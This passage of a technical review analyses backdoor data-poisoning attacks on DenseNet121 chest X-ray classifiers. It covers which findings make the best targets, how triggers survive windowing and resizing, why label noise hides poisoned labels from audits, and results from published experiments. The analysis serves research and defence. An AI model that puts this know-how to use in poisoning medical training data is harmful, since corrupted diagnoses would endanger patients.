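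## How chest X-ray data differ from natural-image benchmarks

Researchers have developed most backdoor attacks and defences on everyday photographs, mainly from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny images of animals and vehicles. ImageNet is much larger, and DenseNet121 usually gets its starting weights from training on it. Results from either dataset may not carry over to chest X-rays, because both the labels and the images differ.

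| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 60,000 | About 1.3 million for training | 112,120 |
| Size in pixels | 32 × 32 | Varies, often several hundred a side | 1,024 × 1,024 |
| Colour | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labels per image | One of 10 | One of 1,000 | Any number of 14 |
| Images per label | 6,000 each | About 730 to 1,300 in training | 227 for hernia, 13,307 for effusion |
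| Source of labels | People looking at the images | People looking at the images | Software reading reports |

### Several findings in one image

Each CIFAR-10 image has a single label, such as "cat" or "truck", but a chest X-ray may show several diseases at once. In ChestX-ray8, Wang and colleagues counted 1,062 images with pneumonia, of which 703 also had at least one of the other seven findings. The same was true of 4,017 of the 6,331 images with effusion.

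A chest X-ray can have several labels at once, which helps the attacker. Changing one label leaves the others correct, and the other findings can make the false label plausible. For example, infiltration, a loose term for a hazy area in the lung, often occurs with effusion and atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), so a false infiltration label would not look odd on an image that shows both. The defender can rule out only contradictory combinations, such as "no finding" alongside pneumonia.

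Multiple labels also complicate defences that sort training images by class and look for an unusual group within each one. A radiograph with three findings belongs in three classes, so each class is more varied and poisoned images may stand out less.

Overlapping findings might make a backdoor easier to notice. *RoentMod* (2025) describes software that alters real radiographs to test what a classifier responds to, and its results suggest that classifiers trained on many findings may use one disease as a cue for another. A trigger that raises the effusion score might then raise the atelectasis score too, though this appears to be untested.

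### Rare findings and wrong labels

The counts in the next table come from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. The two label-accuracy columns come from *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, for which a radiologist reviewed 50 images per label. Under the lenient rule, a label counted as right if the image could plausibly show the finding. The strict rule was closer to normal clinical practice. The last column shows the calculated share of all positive cases that would be poisoned if an attacker changed 250 negative labels to positive.

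| Finding | Images in ChestX-ray14 | Prevalence | Labels right, lenient | Labels right, strict | Poisoned share of positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 13,307 | 11.9% | 74% | 70% | 2% |
| Atelectasis | 11,535 | 10.3% | 80% | 50% | 2% |
| Nodule | 6,323 | 5.6% | 76% | 64% | 4% |
| Consolidation | 4,667 | 4.2% | 80% | 66% | 5% |
| Enlarged heart | 2,772 | 2.5% | 70% | 52% | 8% |
| Emphysema | 2,516 | 2.2% | 14% | 10% | 9% |
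| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 2,303 | 2.1% | 76% | 40% | 10% |
| Pneumonia | 1,353 | 1.2% | 60% | 50% | 16% |
| Hernia | 227 | 0.2% | 94% | 78% | 52% |

The poisoning rate is 0.22 percent in every row, but the poisoned share of the target finding ranges from 2 to 52 percent. In CIFAR-10's training set, 250 relabelled images would make up about 5 percent of any target class. A rare finding should therefore be a better target for an attacker, because the network learns much of what it knows about that finding from images with the trigger. Developers may strengthen this effect when they correct for class imbalance. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, gave rarer findings more weight in the loss, and this weighting applies to false labels as well as true ones.

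Poisoning is also easier to detect when the target label is rare. The 250 changes would increase pneumonia labels by 18 percent and more than double hernia labels. But someone would have to know roughly how many cases to expect, and that varies widely between hospitals. Pneumonia labels appear on 34.2 percent of the images that Zech and colleagues obtained from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. In *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025), the infiltration label appears on 21 of 161,056 images from one collection, or 0.013 percent, compared with 9.5 percent in ChestX-ray8. This gap probably has more to do with how radiologists use the word "infiltration" than with differences between patients.

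Clean-label poisoning is harder when the target finding is rare, because the attacker needs real cases to add the trigger to. *VinDr-CXR* (2020), a collection that radiologists labelled from the images, has one fractured collarbone among 15,000 training scans.

Wrong labels are common even without an attacker. Of the images labelled as emphysema, a lung disease, 86 percent instead showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The labelling software had matched the word without distinguishing its two meanings. Incomplete reports cause other errors, since a radiologist may write only "no change" or leave out a finding that the referring doctor already knows about. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that most labelling software assigns labels to a whole examination, so an image can have a label for something visible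 only in another view.

For comparison, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found errors in about 6 percent of ImageNet's validation labels. The two measurements aren't equivalent, because the radiologist checked separate samples for each finding, but the difference is big enough to matter when looking for poisoned labels.

Suppose an auditor examines 50 random images labelled as pneumonia. By the lenient rule, about 20 of the labels will be wrong in the untouched dataset. After an attacker adds 250 false positives, the expected number rises to about 25, an increase that could easily be chance. In an ImageNet class with 1,300 images and 6 percent errors, adding 250 false positives would raise the expected number of wrong labels in a sample of 50 from 3 to 11, an increase the auditor would easily notice.

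The choice of finding matters because experts agree much more on some than on others. For *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists independently labelled 650 images from Cambridge without seeing the reports. Their agreement was 0.67 for effusion and 0.15 for atelectasis, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A false effusion label is therefore easier to challenge than a false atelectasis label, which a second radiologist may well defend.

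When labels are mined from reports, a defender can rerun the labelling software to find labels that an attacker changed without changing the reports. This check is feasible for MIMIC-CXR, which includes its reports, but outsiders can't do it for ChestX-ray14, which doesn't. The check has also become easier because large language models can now extract labels from reports without custom training, according to *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* (2025).

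### Windowing and shrinking

A digital radiograph has about 3,000 to 4,000 grey levels, compared with 256 per colour channel in an ordinary photograph. Before display or conversion, software applies a window, which spreads a selected range of the stored values over 256 output levels. Values below the range become black, and those above it become white. Wang and colleagues used the default window stored in each file.

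Suppose a file has 4,096 grey levels and a faint trigger brightens a patch by 4 of them. If the window used to convert the file to 8 bits covers the full range, each output level spans 16 stored levels, so only about a quarter of the patch's pixels change, each by one output level. If the window is 1,024 levels wide, each output level spans 4 stored levels, so every pixel in the patch rises by one output level. If the patch's pixel values fall outside the window, the conversion removes the trigger.

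Shrinking an image removes fine detail in a similar way. If the software averages pixels, reducing a typical radiograph to 224 by 224 merges about 120 original pixels into each new one. Brightening a single original pixel by 60 levels would then raise the average by half a level, which rounding might erase. Fine patterns of alternating light and dark pixels cancel out, while a slight brightening of a whole corner remains almost unchanged. Resizing methods that sample only some of the original pixels would give different results.

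Both steps tend to help the defender against faint or fine triggers but make little difference to large, bright ones. An attacker who edits images after conversion avoids the problem during training, but the trigger on a patient's X-ray must still survive the hospital's processing. Windowing can also help the attacker if the model and the radiologist use different windows, because a mark in the model's input might be invisible on the radiologist's screen. These calculations concern only pixel values. Apparently no one has tested how much either step weakens a backdoor in a trained DenseNet121.

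### Positioning, borders and side markers

Chest X-rays look much alike, with the spine in the middle, a lung on each side and usually some black background near the edges. A white square added to the corner as a trigger will usually fall on black, so it looks nearly the same every time and should be easier for a network to learn than the same square in CIFAR-10 pictures, where the corner may show grass, sky or snow. Pen marks and the dark background itself can also serve as triggers.

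Because chest X-rays are positioned uniformly, a defender can also use a simple average of many images to reveal anything that always appears in the same place. At a poisoning rate of 0.22 percent, a pure white square on a black background would raise the whole dataset's average at that spot by about half a grey level out of 255, too little to see. But if the target label is pneumonia, the square would appear in 16 percent of the positive images and raise their average there by about 40 levels. Averaging the images for each finding separately could therefore expose a fixed trigger on a rare finding, but it would do little against a trigger whose position varies.

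A small white shape used as a trigger is less suspicious in the corner of a chest X-ray than in a CIFAR-10 image, because technicians place a metal L or R beside the patient to show which side is which, and software may print more text onto the image. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes free software that checks large collections for data-quality problems and suggests images for manual review. The software was designed to reduce accidental bias, and its value against deliberate triggers is unknown.

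### Small lesions and repeated patients

In most CIFAR-10 pictures the object fills much of the frame, but a lung nodule 1 centimetre wide on a standard 35 by 43 centimetre film covers about 6 by 5 pixels after the image is shrunk to 224 by 224. Zech and colleagues warn that shrinking removes useful medical detail and can make a network rely more on non-medical cues. Shrinking probably helps the attacker, especially in clean-label poisoning, because a faint nodule interferes less with learning the trigger than a large effusion does.

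ChestX-ray14 also contains many images of the same people. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* reports that 43 percent of the patients have more than one image, and that their images make up 84 percent of the dataset. Eighteen patients have over 100 images each. Many of the repeats probably come from intensive care, where staff may X-ray a patient daily and the images hardly change.

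Repeat X-rays of the same patient could help either the attacker or the defender. If the attacker adds the trigger to one X-ray and changes its label but leaves the previous day's X-ray alone, the network trains on two nearly identical images with different labels, and the trigger is the main difference between them. This could make the trigger unusually easy for the network to learn, and equally easy for a defender to find by subtracting one image from the other. Neither possibility seems to have been tested, and neither arises in CIFAR-10, which has no series of images of one subject over time.

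### Shortcuts

A shortcut is an accidental cue that a model uses instead of signs of disease. Shortcuts are relevant to backdoor poisoning because they show how DenseNet121 behaves when a non-medical feature predicts the label, even though no attacker planted it.

Zech and colleagues trained DenseNet121 in the style of CheXNet, using 158,323 radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. The model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together detected pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on Indiana's images. When the two training sources were tested separately, it scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on NIH images.

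The classifier did better on the combined test set because the hospital alone was a strong predictor of pneumonia. About 92 percent of the pneumonia cases in that set came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20 percent of the other images did. A rule that uses only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, therefore has an AUROC of about 0.5 + (0.92 − 0.20)/2 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule.

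A second DenseNet121 identified the source hospital for 99.95 percent of the NIH images and 99.98 percent of the Mount Sinai images. Side markers were especially informative, but the network did not depend on them. On average, 36 of the 49 cells in its final grid were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95 percent certainty.

Zech and colleagues then varied how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 percent while changing how the cases were split between the hospitals.

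| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on both hospitals | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Models scored better on the hospitals they were trained on when the link between hospital and disease was stronger, but every model trained on unbalanced data scored lower at Indiana than the one trained on balanced data. A backdoor trigger is an extreme case of such a link because the attacker can make the trigger predict the label perfectly.

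DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied a dataset in which image source and diagnosis were accidentally linked, nearly perfectly. They followed a common method of the time, taking 408 COVID-19 images mostly from figures in scientific papers and all the negative images from ChestX-ray14. Any difference between the two sources, however trivial, therefore predicted the disease. For comparison, they built a second dataset from hospitals in one region of Spain. DenseNet121 scored above 0.99 on new images from the dataset it was trained on, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from the other. It lost about half or more of its advantage over the chance level of 0.5.

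They also edited images to test particular cues. Moving the side marker from a COVID-positive image onto a negative one raised the model's score z from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a predicted probability of about one in a million to almost 50 percent. Putting the negative image's marker on the positive one reduced the score from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a confident positive. These figures come from a single pair of images, but swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size rarely had such a large effect.

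DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent. Later work suggests that careful data collection helps reduce shortcuts. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used DenseNet-based detectors to check COVID-19 datasets for specific shortcuts. It found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in a dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three curated by medical professionals.

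Newer models still use shortcuts. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that a model asked to separate normal from abnormal CheXpert images relied partly on "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), which examines shortcuts in a model trained on images and text, cites an earlier experiment by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. In that experiment, a DenseNet121 trained on ChestX-ray14 detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.940 when the image showed a chest drain and 0.770 when it didn't. Drains treat pneumothorax, and 80 percent of the pneumothorax cases in a radiologist's sample had one. The model therefore performed worse on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

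Shortcuts and backdoors both arise when a network learns a cue with no medical meaning because it predicts the label. Nobody chose to link Mount Sinai's markers to pneumonia, and the link is imperfect because many patients there don't have pneumonia. In a backdoor, an attacker picks a cue that is rare in clean images and easy to add when needed. Because of that rarity, testing at another hospital rarely exposes a backdoor, though it often exposes a shortcut.

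The distinction between a shortcut and a backdoor is not always clear. Someone who knows that a model responds to a certain side marker could exploit that response without poisoning any data, and the marker swap by DeGrave and colleagues shows roughly how. Shortcuts also make a backdoor harder to recognize, because when a hospital finds that its model reacts strongly to a mark in the corner of an image, the most likely explanation is that the model learned this by accident.

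### How test scores can mislead

Averaging AUROC over 14 findings hides failures on individual ones, so reporting each finding separately helps defenders detect a backdoor. If the score for one finding collapses from 0.85 to 0.50, the mean falls by only 0.025. Damage from a backdoor with a natural trigger can be even harder to see. If the backdoor pushes 5 percent of pneumonia cases to the bottom of the ranking, an AUROC of 0.80 for pneumonia becomes 0.76, and the mean falls by 0.003, less than the spread among Seelaboyina and Khan's three training runs with identical settings.

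A classifier's score also depends on whether the reference labels come from the images or from the written reports. In the study by Fytas and colleagues, Cambridge radiologists labelled the two separately. Of the 794 findings they marked positive from the images, 469 were negative according to the reports, and of the 618 they marked positive from the reports, 245 were negative according to the images. Fytas and colleagues then scored a range of classifiers, including several DenseNet121s, against both sets of labels. For consolidation, the mean AUROC was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.71 against the report labels, and the model that ranked first on the image labels ranked 13th on the report labels. Averaging the scores over four findings hid much of this change in ranking, and the same model came first each time.

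Label errors matter less in ImageNet and CIFAR-10 than in chest X-ray datasets. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* found that correcting the test labels in these two benchmarks did not change the ranking of models.

In backdoor experiments, the choice of reference standard affects the measured attack success rate as well as clean performance. Some test images labelled negative for atelectasis will actually show it. If the model reports atelectasis on one of these images, the experiment counts a correct answer as a successful attack. Researchers can reduce this problem by running each image with and without the trigger and counting only the predictions that change.

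Results from a single dataset are also weak evidence for a general conclusion. Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 16 publications on adversarial examples for chest X-rays and found that every one used a single chest X-ray dataset and nine reduced the task to a yes-or-no question. Their own tests on three datasets and seven models gave conflicting results on how robust the classifiers were. That work concerned attacks on trained models, but there is no reason to expect poisoning to be less sensitive to the choice of data.

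### Medical thumbnails

Some backdoor studies use 28×28-pixel medical images, such as those in PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of children's chest X-rays labelled only for pneumonia. These images are quick to train on and, like full-size radiographs, are greyscale and consistently positioned, but they lack most of the other properties that matter.

A thumbnail has 784 pixels, compared with 50,176 in DenseNet121's usual input. A 3-by-3-pixel trigger covers 1.1 percent of the thumbnail but only 0.02 percent of the larger image, so results for a "small patch" aren't comparable between the two sizes. At thumbnail size, a 1-centimetre nodule on an adult chest film would be less than one pixel wide, and most side markers would be unreadable. Because the dataset has only one label, it can't be used to test whether a trigger for one finding affects the others.

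The standard DenseNet121 can't process a 28 by 28 image because it halves the width and height so many times that nothing is left for the last block. Researchers must enlarge the thumbnail, which adds no detail, or alter the network. Thumbnails are an easy first test for a defence, but a defence that fails on them might still work on full-sized radiographs, where the trigger is a much smaller part of the image and the activations vary in other ways.

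## The experiment that planted a backdoor in DenseNet121

In *Explainability Matters*, first posted in December 2020, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) tested a backdoor on DenseNet121 trained on ChestX-ray14. The paper remains the most direct evidence on whether this network can learn a hidden trigger from poisoned X-rays. They report that a black patch of 3 by 3 pixels made the network predict the attacker's chosen finding almost every time, while its performance on clean images barely changed. The evidence supports this effect for patches of 9 and 16 pixels at a very high poisoning rate, but it is much weaker for smaller patches.

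### The attack

The attacker in this experiment can put altered images and labels into the training set before training starts, but has no part in the training. The attacker doesn't know how long training will last, what settings it will use or how the software will process the images. The user accepts the finished model if it does well enough on an independent test set. Someone who tampers with a hospital's archive or posts an altered copy of a public dataset would be in the attacker's position.

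A simple formula describes how the attacker adds the trigger:

x′ = x(1 − m) + rm

Here x is the original image, r holds the trigger's pixel values, and m is a mask that equals 1 inside the trigger patch and 0 elsewhere. The multiplication works pixel by pixel, so the trigger's values replace those inside the patch and leave the rest of the image unchanged. The patch was black (r = 0), so a pixel inside it with a brightness of 180 became 180 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0.

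For every altered image, the attacker sets the target finding to 1 and the other 13 findings to 0. If the target is effusion, an X-ray that shows a pneumothorax and a nodule gets only the label "effusion". The network therefore learns to report the target finding falsely and miss the real findings when the patch is present. This differs from the white-square example, in which the attacker changed only the pneumothorax label.

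Nwadike and colleagues did not test a trigger for "no disease", which would set all 14 labels to 0. Kulkarni, Guo and Huang (2026), in *X-Mark*, ran a similar test on CheXpert with ResNet18 instead of DenseNet121. They used a fixed patch as the trigger, "No Finding" as the target label and a poisoning rate of 10 percent. The network predicted "No Finding" for every test image that had the patch but lacked this label. Its accuracy on images without the patch was 80.7 percent, compared with 81.9 percent for a network trained on clean data.

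The poisoning rate in the DenseNet121 experiment was far higher, at 40 percent. That would be about 45,000 images in the whole of ChestX-ray14, 180 times as many as the 250 that Abtahi and colleagues have in mind. Poisoning on that scale would also be easy to notice. If the target were effusion, the share of images with that label would rise from 12 percent to about 47 percent, and every other finding would lose about 40 percent of its positive labels.

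### Four measures of success

Each image can have several findings, so an attack can succeed in one respect and fail in another. Nwadike and colleagues therefore used four measures. The table below gives made-up scores for three patients, with effusion as the target.

| Patient | True finding | Scores without the patch (effusion, nodule, pneumonia) | Scores with the patch (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|
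| A | Nodule | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.95, 0.30, 0.10 |
| B | None | 0.30, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 |
| C | Effusion | 0.50, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.97, 0.05, 0.15 |

The attack success rate is the share of patients without the target finding whose target score reaches a chosen threshold once the patch is present. Here, those patients are A and B. At a threshold of 0.6, both reach it, so the rate is 100 percent. At 0.9, only A does, so the rate is 50 percent.

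The other three measures are micro-averaged AUROCs. Nwadike and colleagues pool the scores for all patients and all findings into one list, then calculate how often a score with a positive label exceeds one with a negative label. Most papers instead report the average of 14 separate AUROCs.

AUROC-NN ("normal image, normal label") measures clean performance. Without the patch, the two scores with positive labels are 0.70 for A's nodule and 0.50 for C's effusion. Comparing each of them with each of the seven other scores makes 14 comparisons. The score with the positive label is higher in 13 of them, so AUROC-NN is 13/14, or 0.93.

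AUROC-TT ("triggered image, triggered label") compares the scores on patched images with the attacker's false labels. The three effusion scores, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.97, now count as the positives. Each is higher than all six other scores, so AUROC-TT is 1.00.

AUROC-TN ("triggered image, normal label") compares the same scores with the patients' true findings. C's effusion score is higher than all seven negatives, but A's nodule score, 0.30, is lower than the false effusion scores of A and B. The scores therefore rank 12 of the 14 positive-negative pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC-TN of 0.86. A low AUROC-TN is good for the attacker because it means the patch has moved the predictions away from the true findings.

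Pooling inflates these figures relative to ordinary AUROCs, because a network can raise its pooled score just by rating common findings as more likely than rare ones. A program that ignored the image and always gave each finding its overall frequency in ChestX-ray14 would average 0.50 over 14 separate AUROCs, but its pooled AUROC would be about 0.75. The clean scores of about 0.85 in this experiment are therefore not comparable with CheXNet's 0.841.

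### Results

Nwadike and colleagues tried square patches of 1, 4, 9 and 16 black pixels in the centre of the image. They trained the network four times for each condition, with different random seeds. The table gives the highest score in any epoch (one pass through the training data), averaged over the four runs.

| Measure | Clean control | 1 pixel | 4 pixels | 9 pixels | 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
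| Attack success rate, threshold 0.6 | 0.574 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Attack success rate, threshold 0.9 | 0.268 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| AUROC-TT | 0.852 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AUROC-NN | 0.846 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.851 | 0.850 |
| AUROC-TN | 0.848 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.704 | 0.727 |

The 9-pixel and 16-pixel patches changed what the network predicted. AUROC-NN and AUROC-TN both use true labels and differ only in whether the patch is present. With the 9-pixel patch, the score fell from 0.851 on clean images to 0.704 on patched ones, below the 0.75 of the program that does not use the image. The clean score stayed level with the control's despite the many false labels in the training set. The network had evidently learned to treat patched images as a separate case.

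A second experiment compared a patch in the centre with a patch at a random place in each image. Its results also include the lowest score in any epoch. The highest scores for the central patch match those for 9 pixels in the table above, so the patch was evidently the 3 by 3 one.

| Measure | Centre, lowest | Centre, highest | Random, lowest | Random, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, threshold 0.6 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.994 |
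| Attack success rate, threshold 0.9 | 0.674 | 0.998 | 0.902 | 0.991 |
| AUROC-NN | 0.813 | 0.851 | 0.815 | 0.848 |
| AUROC-TN | 0.539 | 0.704 | 0.579 | 0.696 |

The attack works about as well when the patch's position varies between images as when it is fixed, so a defender could not count on finding the patch by averaging many training images. This is slightly surprising, because a black patch changes nothing when it lands on the black background beside the patient.

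The third experiment tested how many triggered images a test set could contain before its overall AUROC revealed the attack. The highest AUROC was 0.852 when 1 in 1,000 images had the patch, 0.847 when 1 in 100 did, and 0.662 when half did. An attacker who used the trigger sparingly would therefore barely lower this score. For 1 in 10, the paper lists a "minimum" of 0.793 and a "maximum" of 0.761. The two were probably swapped, since exchanging them makes both the minimum and the maximum decline steadily.

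### What the highest scores hide

Reporting each measure at its best epoch is a problem because the best epochs may differ. A hospital uses a single saved version of the network, and the attacker in this scenario doesn't choose which. CheXNet's developers, for example, kept the version with the lowest validation loss. Nwadike and colleagues give the range over all epochs but not the success rate in the version such a rule would have selected.

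For the central 9-pixel patch, the choice matters only at the stricter threshold. The success rate at a threshold of 0.6 never averaged less than 0.994, but at 0.9 it fell to 0.674 in the worst epoch, with a standard deviation of 0.239 among the four runs. The standard deviation printed for the 0.994 average, 0.031, must be a mistake, because four rates with that average, none of them above 1, can't have a standard deviation of more than about 0.013.

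The clean control networks had no backdoor, yet their maximum attack success rate at the lower threshold averaged 0.574, with a standard deviation of 0.269. In its worst epoch, the average control network therefore predicted the target finding on more than half of the images that didn't have it. That error rate is too high for a useful classifier and may have occurred early in training, before the outputs stabilized. The result shows that a high maximum success rate doesn't require a backdoor.

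AUROC-TT has a similar weakness. If the target is effusion and 40 percent of the training images are relabelled, a network that never detects the patch has a best general prediction of 0.47 for effusion, while its predictions for the other findings mostly stay near or below 0.1. The effusion score will be the highest on nearly every image, with or without a patch, so AUROC-TT will be close to 1.00 even though the network has learned no trigger.

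These two problems undermine the results for the smallest patches. With 1 or 4 pixels, the highest AUROC-TN and the highest AUROC-NN are both 0.824. If the patch had worked in every epoch, AUROC-TN should have been lower, so at some point in training the network apparently classified patched images as accurately as clean ones. The success rate of 1.000 may come from other epochs in which the network had learned the trigger, or from an epoch in which it predicted the target for every image, as the control sometimes nearly did. A false-alarm rate on clean images from the same epoch as the success rate would distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

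Nwadike and colleagues noticed part of this. They write that the attack becomes more successful beyond 2 by 2 pixels, and they mark a "minimum size threshold" on their graph. They also say that even one pixel can reach a high maximum success rate. That matches the figures, but readers could easily take it as proof that a one-pixel backdoor works on X-rays.

Gu and colleagues did show this for handwritten digits. Their poisoned network gave the attacker's chosen answer on at least 99.9 percent of digits with one bright pixel added. But those images have only 784 pixels, and the corner is always dark. An unpoisoned X-ray classifier seems insensitive to single pixels. In *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), single-pixel changes fooled none of the networks on 200 ChestX-ray14 images.

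The threshold between 4 and 9 pixels may not apply to other set-ups either, because Nwadike and colleagues don't state the image size. If someone adds a 9-pixel patch to a 1,024 by 1,024 image and the software then shrinks it to 224 by 224 by averaging, each new pixel combines about 21 old ones. The patch then darkens a single new pixel by less than half. If they add the same patch after shrinking, it blacks out nine whole pixels. An attacker who doesn't know how the software will process the images can't be sure which case applies.

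The clean comparison is also less exact than the table suggests. The control's AUROC-NN of 0.846 has a standard deviation of 0.045, at least ten times that of any poisoned network. The drop to 0.824 with the smaller patches and the slight rise to 0.851 with 9 pixels could therefore both be chance. The figures still support the weaker claim that a user who saw only the clean score would have no reason for suspicion.

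The paper also uses heat maps to argue that a doctor could spot the trigger.

### Whether dense connections help the trigger

DenseNet121 would plausibly learn small triggers easily. A black patch is a simple pattern of edges, which filters in the first layers can detect. Later layers in a dense block receive those filters' maps directly, whereas in a plain network the signal has to pass through every layer in between. During training, gradients travel back along the same short paths, which should help the early filters adapt to the patch.

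But this direct access ends at the next transition layer, so the last block never receives the first block's maps in their original form. A plain network can also learn to pass on a useful signal, though perhaps more slowly.

Experiments on related designs suggest that the connections affect where a network stores a backdoor more than whether it learns one. In *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied ResNet-18, whose skip connections add a layer's input to its output. Weakening the training signal through these connections hardly changed the attack success rate on CIFAR-10. When they weakened the connections themselves in a network that had already learned the backdoor, the attack often failed sooner than ordinary classification did. On traffic signs, removing the skip connection from selected layers cut the success of a patch trigger from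 95.4 to 0.7 percent and reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the same step also cut clean accuracy from 92 to 14 percent. A network may thus rely on skip connections for the trigger when it has them, but it can learn the trigger without them.

*Skip Connections Matter* (2020) found that skip connections, including those in DenseNets, make it easier to calculate image changes that fool several different networks. That is a weakness to adversarial examples, and it provides little evidence about poisoned training data.

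Broader comparisons don't point to skip connections as the main cause of vulnerability. For *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained 11,120 backdoored networks of four types on small photographs and digits, some enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. VGG was usually the least robust and AlexNet the most, and neither has skip connections. Trigger size mattered more than the poisoning rate, which fits the jump between 4 and 9 pixels on X-rays.

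In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that attack success varied widely between networks on flower photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. A black square used as the trigger succeeded on 75 percent of test images with ResNet-50, 65 percent with NasNet and 33 percent with NasNet-Mobile. On CIFAR-10, the success rates for the same three networks were 74, 74 and 67 percent. A ranking from one dataset may therefore be a poor guide to the ranking on another, and neither ranking includes a DenseNet.

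Coduri (2025), in *Evaluating Backdoor Attacks Over Centralized and Distributed Medical Image Processing*, compared two very different networks, VGG-16 and the much smaller MobileNetV2. He trained both on a set of brain MRI scans after poisoning 10 percent of it, and the attack's success rates were 99.9 and 98.9 percent. When he trained only the final classification layers, the rates fell to 9.3 and 30.7 percent, so how much of the network he retrained mattered far more than its design.

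*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) includes DenseNet121 alongside DenseNet169, ResNets and VGGs. The study looked for patterns that act as triggers even though nobody planted them. Patterns found using a varied set of networks also worked on other networks, and the study attributes this more to the dataset than to the architecture. Dense connections don't stand out in these results either, though planted backdoors could behave differently.

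The literature lacks an experiment that trains DenseNet121 and several other networks on the same poisoned X-rays, with the same small patch. BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and defences, supports the larger DenseNet-161, but its datasets consist of small photographs. The newer *BackdoorBench* (2024) tests poisoning rates from 0.1 to 10 percent on four networks, none of them a DenseNet. For now there is no good reason to think that replacing DenseNet121 with another common network would prevent a backdoor.

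### Poisoning rates of 1 percent or less

No one appears to have published a test in which an attacker changes 1 percent or less of the images used to train DenseNet121 on full-size chest X-rays with several possible findings. The closest work differs in at least one important respect.

Kulkarni and colleagues used the most similar images. They designed X-Mark for dataset owners who want to prove that someone used their X-rays without permission. The owner plants a harmless backdoor in the dataset and later checks whether a suspect model responds to it. The marks differ from image to image, the labels stay correct, and the target is again "No Finding". At a marking rate of 1 percent and an input size of 224 by 224, ResNet18 gave the target label to every marked test image whose true label was different. At a rate of 10 percent, the marks also worked on a larger ResNet and two VGGs.

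Unpoisoned models also respond to these marks. Kulkarni and colleagues trained the program that makes the marks to push an unpoisoned classifier toward the target label, so each mark is partly an adversarial example. The marks raised the average probability of the target label by 0.26 in an unpoisoned network, compared with 0.84 in a poisoned one. The attack's success rate was high even at a poisoning rate of 0.01 percent, which they attribute to this sensitivity rather than to the backdoor. The 100 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about how few poisoned images a plain patch would need, and they tested the plain patch only at a poisoning rate of 10 percent.

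Photographs offer cleaner evidence at this image size. In *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023), altering 30 of 4,921 face photographs (0.61 percent) gave a 95.4 percent success rate with ResNet18. Truong and colleagues altered about 2 percent of their flower photographs. With ResNet-50, their black square succeeded 75 percent of the time in one set of runs and 82 percent in another, although it covered 484 pixels. Both datasets are small, with one label per image, and the two studies' results differ too much to suggest a simple rule.

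A backdoor with a poisoning rate of only 1 percent succeeded 98.9 percent of the time on PneumoniaMNIST's chest X-ray thumbnails, according to *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026). On full-size images, *Poisoned Lung* (2026), a master's thesis from Aalborg University, confirms that backdoors can be planted in ChestX-ray14 classifiers without much loss of overall performance. The thesis used a pixel patch, a smooth warp and a change to the image's frequencies as triggers.

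With CheXNet's batch size of 16, a poisoning rate of 40 percent puts about six patched images in each batch. If only 250 images in all of ChestX-ray14 were patched, one would appear about every 28 batches, and over 12 epochs the network would train on patched images 3,000 times instead of about 540,000. At that lower rate, a patch of 9 pixels might be too faint a cue, and the attacker might need a larger one.

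## Triggers other than a small patch

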